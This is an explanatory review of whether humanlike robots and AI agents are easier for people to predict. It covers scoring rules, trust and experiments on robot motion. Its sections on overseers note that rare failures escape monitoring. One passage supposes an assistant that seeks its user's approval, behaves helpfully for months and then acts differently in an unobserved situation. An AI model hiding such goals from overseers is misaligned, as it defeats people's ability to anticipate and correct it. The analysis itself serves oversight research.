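# Does Making an Agent More Humanlike Make It Easier for People to Predict?

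## What the question asks and how prediction is measured

Developers often make robots, game-playing programs and chatbots resemble people. A robot may have a face and two arms, a chess program may copy the moves of human players, and a chatbot may write in the first person about what it wants. One common argument for this is that it makes machines easier to predict. Anyone who works near a machine, or who must stop it when it goes wrong, needs some idea of what it will do next, and people have a lifetime of practice anticipating other people.

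Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* that people should find humanlike AI easier to predict. People cooperate by simulating what others think and will do, so if an AI system follows human patterns of reasoning and behavior, its users should be able to build an accurate mental model of it and predict its actions. Familiar behavior should also take less mental effort to follow. This is plausible, but the paper offers it as motivation and doesn't test it. In its experiment, 117 people answered questions from nine AI benchmarks, and nobody tried to predict a machine's behavior.

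The rival claim comes from *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which reviews the benefits and risks of AI agents property by property. Under humanlikeness, it lists companionship and simulations of how groups of people would react as benefits, but not easier prediction. The risk it lists is that users anthropomorphise the system (credit it with human qualities), then rely on it too heavily and trust it when they should not. This claim is also argued from existing literature, without new measurements.

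Both claims could be true at once. Making an agent more humanlike might make people's predictions slightly more accurate but make people much more confident in them, leaving them less able to catch the agent's mistakes. To tell these effects apart, researchers need to measure accuracy separately from confidence.

### What "humanlike" can mean

A machine can resemble a person in its appearance, movement, choices or language, and it can be humanlike in any one of these ways without the others.

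*Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes humanlike appearance in terms of body shape, such as having a head, a face, a torso, arms and legs. An agent can move like a human without looking like one. A bare robot arm does so if it slows down before it touches a cup, as a person's hand does, and *ELEGNT* (2025) tested expressive movements on a robot without a human form. Choices are the actions an agent picks. A chess program that falls for a trap that catches most club players chooses like a human, even though it has no body. For humanlike language, *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) gives the examples "I'm sad" and "I want to help", which imply that the chatbot has feelings and intentions.

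Human qualities in a machine come in degrees. It also matters whether designers built a quality in or people only perceive it. A face can lead people to think a program chooses as humans do when it doesn't. They may then rely on projection, which means predicting what a machine will do by assuming that it chooses, succeeds or fails as people do, or as they themselves would.

Humanlike choices need the most careful definition because the forecasting argument depends on them. Ying and colleagues define a humanlike system as one that shows human patterns of error and uncertainty, and whose answers vary as answers vary across a population. A "human-level" system, by contrast, matches people's accuracy. A program that solves mathematics problems by methods no person would use is human-level without being humanlike. Their definition covers only outputs, and they point out that a system could reach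 humanlike judgments through entirely nonhuman internal representations. Resemblance on familiar questions therefore doesn't guarantee resemblance on new ones, where an observer most needs a forecast. They also warn that copying human errors may be counterproductive where a task has a correct answer, as in theorem proving. A designer may therefore have to give up some performance to get humanlike predictability.

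The most direct way to produce humanlike choices is behavioral cloning. Engineers record people doing a task and store each moment as a pair of the situation (such as a camera image or a board position) and the action the person took. They then train a model that takes in a situation s and outputs a probability π(a | s) for each available action a. Training adjusts the model to raise the sum of log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs, so that the recorded actions get high probabilities. Training doesn't use any information about whether an action was good, unlike reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. A cloned agent can always take the most probable action, which tends to make it steadier than the people it copies, or draw actions at random according to the probabilities, which reproduces more of their variety.

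Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, propose using the same kind of recording to fit a model to human demonstrations of a task, then treating the result as an estimate of what observers expect a robot to do. That assumes people expect a robot to do roughly what they would do or approve of themselves, which is close to the point in dispute. Pagliarani and colleagues call the estimate a proxy and want researchers to check it against how well people anticipate the robot.

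### Predictability and legibility

Suppose a robot hand reaches for one of two bottles that stand close together on a table. An observer who knows that the left bottle is the target expects a straight reach, so a straight reach is predictable. An observer who does not know the target learns little from it, because most of the path would look the same for either bottle. If the hand swings out to the left early on, that observer can identify the target sooner. This makes the motion more legible, but less predictable to an observer who knows the target and expects a straight reach.

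Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, distinguish predictable motion, which matches what an observer expects given the goal, from legible motion, which lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently. They compare predictable motion to the everyday handwriting that friends would expect to find in someone's diary, and legible motion to handwriting made deliberately clear for someone else. When only one goal could explain a movement, a predictable motion is also legible, which may be why people tend to confuse the two.

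Neither definition requires the motion to look human. In the model that Dragan and Srinivasa formalize, the observer expects the robot to be efficient, and the efficient path for a robot with unusual joints may look nothing like a person's reach. So a robot can also be made predictable by moving efficiently, without imitating people. Outside motion planning, "predictable" also has a broader meaning. An agent is predictable to the extent that observers' forecasts match what it does, whether that is following a path, making a chess move or answering a question.

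### Scoring a forecast

The simplest score is the share of predictions that turn out correct. To measure it, the experimenter stops the action and asks what will happen next. Scholtz describes a version for driving in *Evaluation Methods for Human-System Performance of Intelligent Systems*, a 2002 paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The experimenter freezes a simulated drive, blanks the screen and asks how likely the car in front is to move into the far left lane. A share of correct answers means little without the number of options, because 60 percent is impressive with ten possible actions but poor with two.

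To measure legibility, experimenters ask an observer to watch a movement and name its goal as soon as they feel sure, then record how long a correct guess took. Observers who guess hastily can be right by luck, so response times need to be reported with error rates. Pagliarani and colleagues propose a smoother measure, which tracks the probability an observer gives to the true goal throughout the movement and weights the early moments most heavily.

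Probabilities carry more information than single guesses. Here, an observer's model is the set of probabilities the observer assigns to what the agent will do next. Log loss scores the model by taking the natural logarithm of the probability given to the action that occurred and reversing the sign. An observer who was certain and right scores 0, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual action approaches zero. Researchers average log loss over trials, and lower is better. Pagliarani and colleagues' predictability measure is the same quantity without the sign reversal, averaged over the steps of a movement.

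Take a delivery robot that stops at nine crossings out of ten and drives straight over the tenth. One observer says "90% likely to stop" every time and another says 99%. Both have backed the right outcome nine times in ten, so their shares correct are equal. Their log losses differ:

The cautious observer's average is (9 × 0.105 + 2.303) / 10 = 0.325, and the confident observer's is (9 × 0.010 + 4.605) / 10 = 0.470.

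The whole difference comes from the crossing where the robot failed to stop.

### Feeling able to predict

A questionnaire measures perceived predictability, meaning how predictable people say an agent is. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, built a scale to measure this. They asked 40 online workers what it means to understand an AI system or to feel able to predict one, and wrote 60 candidate statements. Six experts reviewed the statements, and 25 more workers explained in their own words how they understood them. Then 200 people rated the remaining twelve after seeing examples from an invented program that sorted colored shapes into two classes. The final scale has six statements, each with seven levels of agreement.

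The scale separates three aspects of predictability. The epistemic aspect is whether a person has seen enough of the system, which more observation can fix. The aleatory aspect is whether the system behaves consistently. More observation doesn't help with real randomness, just as fully understanding a die doesn't let someone predict the next roll. The effective aspect is the overall sense of being able to tell what the system will do. In practice, people barely distinguished the three aspects. The correlations between them were about 0.88 to 0.90, so a single average works nearly as well as three separate scores.

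The scale worked as intended with the invented shapes. Ratings differed across five versions of the program, which varied in how many examples people saw and how random the outputs were. The second study, also with 200 people, used a real program that judged restaurant reviews positive or negative by adding up scores for individual words. The program made systematic mistakes, such as labeling "Wasn't good..." as positive. Participants saw 20 examples, predicted the program's output for new sentences and filled in the scale.

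In this study, the simple correlation between ratings and correct predictions was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers added random noise to the word scores, people predicted the program significantly worse, but their ratings did not fall. Highlighting the important words in the text led to higher ratings than showing the same information as bar charts, but did not change how often people predicted correctly. However, in a statistical model that also accounted for trust and other factors, higher ratings were associated with somewhat better predictions. Each noise condition had only 25 people, so the study could have missed a small drop in ratings.

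Schuff and colleagues suspect that familiarity explains the contrast between their two studies. People have their own opinions about whether a review is positive, which may have given them a false sense of knowing what the program would do. They had no such opinions about the shapes. The researchers did not test this explanation, and neither program was designed to seem human. If this explanation is right, though, it is especially relevant to humanlike agents, because they seem familiar to people.

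### Trust and misplaced trust

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust may lead to reliance, which is behavior such as leaving the autopilot on, but other factors also affect reliance. For example, a pilot who trusts an autopilot may have no time to engage it. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, and overtrust when it exceeds that.

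Misplaced trust here means relying on an agent more than its performance in that situation warrants. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The definition specifies the situation because the same reliance may have been sensible while the system worked. People also make the opposite error, as when some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

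People can predict an agent well without trusting it. Someone who can tell that a robot is about to drop a cup predicts it correctly and has good reason not to rely on it. In the restaurant-review study, people who reported more trust in the program tended to predict it less accurately once the statistical model accounted for the other measures.

### Overseers, partners and bystanders

Scholtz divided the people around a robot into supervisors, operators, mechanics, teammates and bystanders. Most questions about prediction involve three roles. A bystander shares the robot's space without giving it commands, and needs some model of its behavior to stay out of its way. A partner works with the agent and has to time their actions to its next ordinary move. An overseer is responsible for watching the agent and stepping in when needed. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires this oversight for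 high-risk systems.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence of a problem is strong enough to justify intervening. Rare failures matter most in this task. If an agent fails once in a thousand runs, the forecast "nothing will go wrong" is correct 99.9% of the time but useless to the person whose job is to catch the failure. Pagliarani and colleagues make a similar point about robots, where one unexplained lunge may outweigh many normal trials. But a partner working with the agent benefits from every small improvement in forecasting its ordinary behavior.

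People are also bad at catching rare events. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labeling items missed a larger share of the targets as targets became rarer. In one condition, where targets made up 10% of the items, they missed over half. Reliable machines make this worse. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports research in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though even then they did worse than people working by hand. A machine that works well can make its overseer less watchful even if it has no humanlike features, so any study that blames misplaced trust on humanlike design has to rule this out.

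No one can give the overseer a complete list of failures to watch for. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers build agents to act flexibly without step-by-step instructions, which makes it impossible to list every sequence of actions in advance. The overseer therefore has to extrapolate, and humanlike choices would help if the agent also failed in humanlike ways. They could mislead the overseer if the agent behaved like a person until it did something no person would do.

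Most of the available experiments test partners or onlookers, usually in short sessions. If an agent fails in one run out of a thousand on average, a participant who watches 40 runs has about a 96% chance of seeing no failures.

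## What theory says about imitation and forecast error

An observer can mispredict an agent because its behavior varies or because the observer has the wrong idea of it. Making the agent imitate people may give observers a better idea of what it will do, but its behavior will also vary as people's does.

### Where the observer's log loss comes from

Suppose that in some situation an agent takes action a with probability p(a), and an observer gives that action probability q(a). The observer loses −log q(a) each time the agent takes action a, so the expected loss is:

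E[−log q(a)] = −Σ p(a) log q(a)

Adding and subtracting Σ p(a) log p(a) leaves the total unchanged but splits it into two parts:

E[−log q(a)] = −Σ p(a) log p(a) + Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the agent's behavior, which measures how much the agent varies when it faces the same situation. Even an observer who knows the agent's exact probabilities has this much loss on average. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from having the wrong probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the observer's probabilities match the agent's exactly.

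The delivery robot from the previous section stops at nine crossings out of ten. The cautious observer predicts a 90% chance of stopping, so the whole loss of 0.325 is entropy. The confident observer predicts 99%, which adds a divergence of 0.145 to the same entropy.

The same split applies to scoring rules other than log loss. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define an entropy and a divergence for every scoring rule, including the "proper" ones, under which forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. The Brier score, another proper rule, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Its expected value is p(1 − p) + (p − q)², where p is the event's true probability and q is the forecast. The first term is the entropy, which Schuff and colleagues call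 aleatory, and the second is the divergence, the only part that more observation can shrink.

If observers already have a good model of people and apply it to an agent that acts like a person, the divergence between their model and the agent's behavior starts small. But if the agent imitates people faithfully, its behavior also has as much entropy as theirs.

### When a perfect imitator is harder to predict

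Suppose people facing a certain choice pick A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and the observer expects these same probabilities from any agent. The losses below are in bits (base-2 logarithms), so an observer who gives a 50% chance to what happens loses one bit.

| Agent | Entropy | Divergence at first | Total loss at first | Loss once learned | Best guesses right at first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
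| Picks A 70% of the time, as people do | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 70% |
| Always picks A | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 | 100% |
| Always picks B | 0 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 0 | 0% |

The machine that always picks A is easier to predict than the perfect imitator from the first forecast, although no group of people behaves that way. The observer is wrong about how it behaves, but this causes little forecast error. For the machine that always picks B, forecast error is large at first and then falls to zero.

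How long the surprise lasts depends on how firmly the observer holds the initial expectation. Suppose the expectation counts as much as ten earlier observations, seven of A and three of B, and the observer adds each new choice to the count. After six straight choices of B, the observer gives B a 9 in 16 chance and loses 0.83 bits on the next one, already less than the observer loses per choice on the imitator. After 16 forecasts, the total loss is lower too. That delay is short for someone who works with the machine every day, but a bystander who meets it once loses the full 1.74 bits.

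The 70% could also describe a population in which each person wavers between A and B, or one in which 70% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B. In the second population, an agent that copies one person can be predicted perfectly once the observer knows which kind of person it copies, but an agent that draws a fresh answer from the whole population each time never becomes perfectly predictable. Ying and colleagues' definition of humanlike AI, under which answers vary as they do across a population, would permit the agent that draws a fresh answer each time.

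People's behavior may also vary for reasons that an observer can see. A driver might let others merge 70% of the time because she does it whenever she isn't late. A passenger who knows whether she is late can predict her better than someone who knows only the 70% figure. If an imitator reproduces only the overall frequency, knowing whether it is late doesn't help the passenger predict it.

Designers can avoid much of the copied variability by having a behavioral clone always take its most probable action, which would make it the always-A machine in this example. The clone would keep the benefit of matching what people usually do, but it would be less humanlike. This assumes that it has learned people's probabilities correctly, and evidence from games shows that clones can behave differently from the people they copy.

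### How an average can hide failures

Now suppose an agent copies people 99% of the time and otherwise does something the observer gave a 0.1% chance. The observer's loss on each departure is about 10 bits, eleven times the loss on an ordinary forecast. Because departures are rare, they raise the average loss only from 0.88 to 0.97 bits. The share of correct best guesses falls from 70% to 69.3%, a difference that a small experiment could not reliably detect.

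An agent that never does anything strange but picks A and B equally often has an average loss of 1.13 bits, so it ranks as less predictable than the agent that acts strangely 1% of the time. That ranking is right for a partner who only needs to know whether A or B comes next, but wrong for an overseer if the strange actions are dangerous.

A careful observer can give the failure a 0.1% chance. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that the agent always acts like a person and that it departs from human behavior in 1% of runs. After 220 runs without a failure, Bayes' rule leaves about a 10% chance that the agent has the 1% failure rate, and so about a 0.1% chance that the next run fails. About one in nine agents with that failure rate would get through 220 runs without failing. If she has one of those agents, she will be most confident in it just before it first fails, even though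 she has reasoned correctly.

Some scores make this harder to see than others. Suppose the observer forecasts only whether the agent will fail, and believes that it fails in 0.1% of runs when the true rate is 1%. Her expected log loss is 25% higher than that of someone who knows the true rate, but her expected Brier score is only 0.8% higher. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so researchers have to choose a rule that suits the application. For oversight, it seems better to report the loss on failures separately than to rely on a single average.

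An overseer may only need to forecast, for example, whether an agent will succeed, rather than each action it takes. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate "validity indicators", such as whether a system will perform a task correctly. It compares systems with the same expected performance, 62.5%, but different patterns of failure. If a system fails on every long task and no short one, its overseer knows when to check its work, which she wouldn't know if the same number of failures were scattered at random. An agent that makes humanlike choices could have either pattern.

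### Why people might have a head start

The case for imitation depends on the claim that people already have a good model of humanlike agents, which would make the divergence small from the start. Two accounts of how people predict each other, one from philosophy and one from neuroscience, support this claim.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a way of predicting behavior that he called the intentional stance. A person treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett contrasted this with the design stance, which relies on knowing how something is meant to work, and the physical stance, which relies on its physical makeup. People routinely use the intentional stance on each other. If a machine has roughly the goals and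 information a person would have, people can predict it the same way without learning anything new.

But the strategy assumes that the agent is rational, and a rational agent need not be humanlike. Dennett's recurring example was a chess-playing computer. Someone who expects the computer to rescue its threatened queen is assuming that it plays well. If the computer copied a weak player's blunders, that assumption would yield correct predictions less often, and predicting its moves would require some knowledge of the mistakes people make.

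A more important objection for oversight is that many sets of goals can explain the same past behavior. An assistant that wants to help its user and one that wants its user's approval may act alike for months, until the user asks for something harmful. Someone using the intentional stance would predict both well during those months, but that success gives no reason to expect the helpful interpretation to hold in a situation nobody has observed.

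An overseer who thinks about a machine only in terms of its goals may also be poorly prepared for breakdowns, such as a broken sensor. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett points out that predicting a chess computer from its physical makeup would involve far too many variables. He adds that people generally reserve this physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

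It's also unclear how much of people's success in predicting each other depends on reasoning about beliefs and desires. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes ROTE, a system that predicts an agent by writing a program that represents its behavior. When people carried out ten tasks in an environment called Construction, ROTE predicted their next action about as accurately as 25 other people did. This suggests that a routine can account for much of what people do in simple tasks. If so, a machine with a fixed routine of its own might be just as easy to learn to predict. The result doesn't show, however, that people predict each other the way ROTE does.

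The motor-simulation account holds that when people watch a movement, they run part of the process they would use to perform it themselves, and that this helps them predict how the movement will continue. The idea gained support in the 1990s, when neuroscientists found brain cells in macaques that fired both when a monkey grasped an object and when it watched someone else do so. On this account, people should find a robot arm's motion easier to predict if it speeds up and slows down as a human arm does, because they can simulate that motion with their own motor system.

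Critics reply that the motor activity may be a result of recognizing an action, not the means of recognizing it. People can also anticipate the motion of a bouncing ball or a striking snake, though their own bodies move like neither, so they must have some other way to forecast motion, such as having seen it often. With practice, an industrial arm that always moves in the same unhuman way could then become as easy to anticipate as a human arm. Even if the account is correct, it covers only how a movement will unfold over the next moment, so it gives no reason to expect that a chatbot's answers will be easier to predict if it is more humanlike.

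### What the observer takes the agent to be

Both accounts hold only if the observer applies what she knows about people to the machine, and she might not. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, make this issue central to their theory. Their observer considers several models of the agent, each with its own goals and abilities, and assigns each a probability. As she watches, she raises the probability of models that made the behavior likely and lowers the probability of the rest.

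Sreedharan and colleagues suggest making the probability of a behavior under a model proportional to e^(−βC), where C is the quantity the agent is supposed to minimize, such as the length of a route. A high β means the observer expects the agent to choose the option with the lowest C almost every time. A low β means she expects it to be sloppy, or that she can't easily tell good options from slightly worse ones. Research on robot motion uses similar models of the observer.

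The important addition is an "unknown" model, which stands for the possibility that the agent is none of the things the observer had in mind. It gives every possible behavior the same small probability, as if the agent acted at random, and the observer starts out giving it little credence. Three measures follow:

- *Explicability* is high when the observer can explain what she has seen without turning to the unknown model.
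- *Legibility* is the probability that she gives to the agent's true goal.
- *Predictability* is the probability that she gives to what the agent does next, averaged over all the models she entertains.

Their example is an office robot on its way to collect coffee. A manager watching it thinks it may be collecting either coffee or mail. The robot could take a long detour that makes it impossible to reach the mail. If the manager is certain those are the only two possibilities, the detour proves the goal is coffee and is therefore highly legible under older definitions.

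Now suppose the manager includes the unknown model, giving it a starting probability of 1% and coffee and mail 49.5% each. The detour has a 1 in 10,000 chance if the robot wants coffee, but a 1 in 100 chance under the unknown model, which treats 100 possible routes as equally likely. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of the detour gives about 0.00005 for coffee and 0.0001 for the unknown model. The manager now thinks it about twice as likely that something else, perhaps a malfunction, explains the detour as that the robot wants coffee.

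Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, tested this with online participants. After a detour of this kind, 27 of 30 people said the robot's goal was neither coffee nor mail. When a different group saw a direct route, 28 of 31 correctly named coffee. The experimenters had suggested the possibility of another goal by mentioning that the robot might have other tasks and drawing a plant and a trash bin on the map. Still, people clearly used the alternative when they had one. In another test, 22 people rated how surprising a route was from 0 to 10. They gave it 8.2 when the map had more routes to the goal and 7.6 when it had fewer. The difference is small, but it fits the theory, which implies that a poor choice is more surprising when the agent has passed up more good ones.

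Human behavior therefore makes an agent easier to predict only if the observer expects it. The perfect imitator picks A 70% of the time. An observer who takes it for an optimizing machine, and believes that B is the best choice, might give B a 95% chance. Her expected loss is then 3.05 bits, compared with 0.88 for someone who expects human choices. The agent is the same in both cases, so the difference is entirely divergence. A face or first-person language could reduce that divergence by prompting her to expect human choices.

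Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) note in *Explicability?* that people can have vastly different expectations about how an agent should carry out a task, so a model learned from a crowd may not suit the individual who is watching. As a partial remedy for robots, Pagliarani and colleagues propose starting from human demonstrations and then giving less weight to motions that make people step in and correct the robot. These corrections would reveal cases where people object to a robot doing what a person would do.

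Chakraborti and colleagues also point out that a plan can fit an observer's expectations and still be unpredictable. If three routes to a door are equally short, an observer will find any of them reasonable but can't say which one the agent will take. Similarly, the observer would find neither A nor B odd from the perfect imitator, yet she guesses wrong 30% of the time. It is easy to mistake a lack of surprise for foresight, which may be one reason people feel they understand a humanlike agent better than they can predict it.

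Meeting expectations can also do harm. An agent that fits none of the observer's models can still choose actions that are likely under one of them. Sreedharan and colleagues compare this to a white lie, because it makes the interaction smoother but reinforces a false belief about the agent.

### Lowering entropy without imitation

Developers can also train an agent to vary less, whether or not the result looks human. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent no incentive to be predictable, and many algorithms deliberately add randomness so that the agent explores. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, add a penalty for unpredictability. Their agent maximizes

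(expected total reward, with later rewards discounted) − k × (entropy rate)

The entropy rate is the average uncertainty about the agent's next state, given its current one, over a long run. The designer sets k, and a larger value makes the agent more predictable but reduces its reward. During training, a separate model learns to forecast the next state from the current state and action. The penalty is high for states and actions where these forecasts tend to be far off, so the agent learns to avoid them.

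In a simulated highway, the agents with the strongest penalty drove about 10% slower on average than agents trained with a standard algorithm, and they stopped overtaking. They scored lower per step, because the simulation rewarded speed, but their episodes lasted longer and their total reward was slightly higher. In a roundabout, the penalized agents instead kept up a constant high speed to get through quickly, since the roundabout was the main source of uncertainty. Human drivers might well find such a car easy to predict, but few would want to drive near it. With a strong penalty, the agents' average reward in the roundabout fell to about 18, from about 29 with a weaker one.

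The penalty covers uncertainty about what happens after the agent has chosen an action but not randomness in the choice itself, which matters when comparing this method with imitation. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the omission makes no difference for agents that always choose the same action in the same state. But in a world where each action in a given state has only one possible outcome, the penalty is zero for every agent, including one that randomly picks action A 70% of the time. The researchers also judge predictability by whether standard statistical methods can forecast the next state, so their results don't show whether people find these agents easier to anticipate.

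The approach lowers H(p) but ignores KL(p‖q), so it could produce the machine that always picks B as readily as the one that always picks A. A designer who knew the observer's model could instead penalize −log q(a) directly. An agent with no other goal would minimize this penalty by always taking the action the observer thinks most likely, which is A in the example. For an observer who expects human behavior, the most predictable agent therefore always does what people most often do, and so varies less than people do.

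## Experiments in which people predict humanlike robots

If people can more easily predict anything that behaves like a person, they should find a robot's movements easier to predict when those movements are humanlike. Several laboratories have tested this by asking people to guess where a movement will end, or by timing how soon they respond to it. The largest effect comes from an experiment set in a simulated factory.

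### Guessing where a robot arm will stop

In *Anthropomorphic Design of Human-Robot Interaction in Assembly Cells* (2014), Kuz, Faber and colleagues showed 29 men a virtual gantry robot, an industrial machine whose arm hangs from an overhead frame. The robot carried a cylinder to one of 20 fields on a grid, and each man clicked on the field he expected it to reach, as quickly and accurately as he could. The men were engineering students or recent graduates, and more than a third had worked with robots before.

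To create the movements, the researchers tracked a person's wrist while that person placed an object at different spots on a table. The robot followed these paths in both conditions, copying the person's changes of speed in one and moving at a constant speed in the other. It went to every field once in each condition, so each man saw 40 movements, in shuffled order.

The men took 1,630 milliseconds on average to respond to the human speed profile and 2,040 to the constant one. They were also right more often, although the paper reports this in an unusual way, as each condition's share of all the correct guesses, all the wrong ones and all the missing ones. For example, 60.2% of the 676 correct guesses came from the human profile. These shares are enough to work out the counts for the 580 trials in each condition:

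| Speed profile | Correct | Wrong | No guess in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 407 (70%) | 117 (20%) | 56 (10%) |
| Constant | 269 (46%) | 141 (24%) | 170 (29%) |

Random guessing would be right 5% of the time, so the men could predict even the constant-speed robot fairly well. Most of the gap between the two profiles comes from trials in which they didn't answer in time. Among the guesses they made, 78% were right with the human profile and 66% with the constant one.

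The significance test on these counts treats all 1,160 trials as independent, but each man contributed 40 of them, so the test overstates how certain the accuracy result is. The test on response times avoids this problem by comparing each man with himself, and it found a very large effect.

In a follow-up with the same kind of virtual robot, Kuz found that participants again made faster and more accurate predictions when the robot moved with the human speed profile, and they also reported less mental effort. *Anthropomorphic motion control of a gantry robot in assembly cells* (Kuz, Mertens and Schlick, 2018) compared humanlike movements with the conventional point-to-point movements of industrial robots. The 20 male participants also predicted the humanlike movements faster and more accurately.

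### Human speed or just slowing down

Kuz and colleagues attribute the advantage to motor simulation, but a simpler explanation is that people slow down before letting go of an object they are placing on a table. An arm that slows down is probably about to stop, so an observer can pick the field just ahead of it. Observers don't have this cue when the arm moves at constant speed.

The human profile also brings the arm close to its target sooner. Suppose both movements last equally long, and the human one follows a minimum-jerk profile, a common approximation of how people reach that makes changes in acceleration as gentle as possible. After a fraction τ of the total time, the arm has covered this fraction of its path:

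10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵

With the human profile, the arm covers about 90% of its path in the first three quarters of the movement time, compared with 75% at constant speed. An observer who waits until the arm has covered 90% of the path would therefore answer about 16% sooner with the human profile, without knowing anything about how people move. The men in the experiment answered 20% sooner.

Response times were also longer for fields farther from the robot, as would be expected if people waited for the arm to slow down or get close. Distance should have mattered less if they recognized the goal from the first moments of a human movement. But distant fields may also have been harder to tell apart from the side.

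The 2014 experiment did not include a robot that brakes in a way no person does, for example by losing speed at a perfectly steady rate. If people predicted that robot equally well, designers could get the benefit by making robots brake early, and copying human speed would be only one way to do that.

### Taking a cube from a robot

A 2008 experiment comes closer to this comparison. In *Human-Robot Interaction in Handing-Over Tasks*, Huber, Rickert and colleagues had a two-armed robot with an animatronic head give each of 12 students six wooden cubes, one at a time. In one condition, the robot's hand followed a minimum-jerk profile. In the other, its joints sped up at a constant rate, held their speed and then braked at a constant rate, as is common in industrial robots. The robot slowed down before the handover in both conditions.

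People still responded sooner to the minimum-jerk motion. The time between the robot's peak speed and the receiver's was 0.39 seconds for that motion and 0.50 seconds for the industrial motion. This analysis covers only eight people, because the researchers excluded three who corrected their reach midway and one whose sensor failed.

Braking can't explain this result as easily, but the motions differed in other ways. The minimum-jerk motion followed a straight line and peaked at about 0.97 meters per second. The industrial motion followed a curve, peaked at 1.46 meters per second and made the arm shake. People's hands follow curved paths when they pass an object, so the minimum-jerk motion, which was meant to be humanlike, had the less humanlike path. The participants rated the two motions as equally humanlike, though they felt safer with the minimum-jerk one.

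Huber, Kupferberg and colleagues (2013), in *Spatiotemporal Movement Planning and Rapid Adaptation for Manual Interaction*, analyzed this experiment again along with handovers by people and by an industrial arm with no head or torso. This time they measured the delay between the giver lifting the cube and the receiver beginning to reach.

| Giver | Minimum-jerk motion | Industrial motion |
| --- | --- | --- |
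| Robot with a humanlike upper body | 0.47 s | 0.61 s |
| Industrial arm | 0.71 s | 0.85 s |

The delay was 0.23 seconds with a human giver. Huber and colleagues had concluded in 2008 that their robot was as predictable as a person, because reaction times did not differ significantly. By the newer measure, people were clearly slower to respond to the robot.

The minimum-jerk motion saved 0.14 seconds with either robot, so its benefit didn't depend on a humanlike body. People responded 0.24 seconds later to the industrial arm than to the humanlike robot, whichever way it moved. Appearance might explain the delay, but different people tested each robot, in a different set-up. In Huber, Lenz and colleagues' *Human Preferences in Industrial Human-Robot Interactions*, the industrial arm stood to one side of the table and took its cubes from a conveyor belt.

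To explain the delays, Huber and colleagues built a model in which the receiver combines two estimates of where the handover will happen. One comes from experience and has variance σₑ², and the other comes from watching the hand and has variance σₘ². When the estimates agree, the variance of the combined estimate is

1 / (1/σₑ² + 1/σₘ²)

which is smaller than either variance alone. The receiver starts to reach once the variance falls below some threshold. If the hand seems to be heading somewhere unexpected, the receiver discards the estimate from experience and has to watch for longer.

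The researchers tested this by training a person to hand over the cubes 20 centimeters to the right of the usual place. Receivers took 0.53 seconds to respond to him, slightly longer than to the humanlike robot with minimum-jerk motion, which used the usual place. People therefore did not necessarily respond early to a human giver if he did something they didn't expect. Receivers got faster over the six handovers as they learned his habit, but they did not improve significantly with the robots.

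In the model, receivers respond later to the industrial motion because their estimate of its endpoint stays inaccurate for longer. A nonhuman path that revealed its endpoint early might work just as well, unless people read human paths better than others. Huber and colleagues don't claim to know which cues people use. To reproduce the longer delays with the industrial arm, they assumed that receivers wanted to be more certain before they moved. If so, people may have predicted the arm's motion just as well but been less willing to act on their predictions. However, they chose the required level of certainty to fit the data, so the fit is weak evidence for this explanation.

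People don't seem to notice these differences in predictability. In *Evaluation of a novel biologically inspired Trajectory Generator in Human-Robot Interaction*, Huber, Radrich and colleagues added a third motion with a curved path closer to a person's. The robot handed cubes to thirty people using each of the three motions, and they rated from 1 to 8 how strongly they agreed that it was "hardly predictable". The averages were 3.07 for the industrial motion, 2.83 for minimum jerk and 3.13 for the most humanlike path, with no significant difference. The researchers had already found that people react sooner to minimum-jerk motion than to industrial motion, but participants here did not rate it significantly more predictable, although they did find it more comfortable.

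### Looking human without moving like a human

To separate appearance from movement, *The role of appearance and motion in action prediction* (Saygin and Stadler, 2012) used videos of Repliee Q2, an android that people can briefly mistake for a woman. One set showed the android with its skin and hair, and another showed it with most of this covering removed to expose wires and metal joints. The android's movements in these two sets matched frame by frame. A third set showed the woman on whom the android was modeled performing the same actions, such as drinking from a cup.

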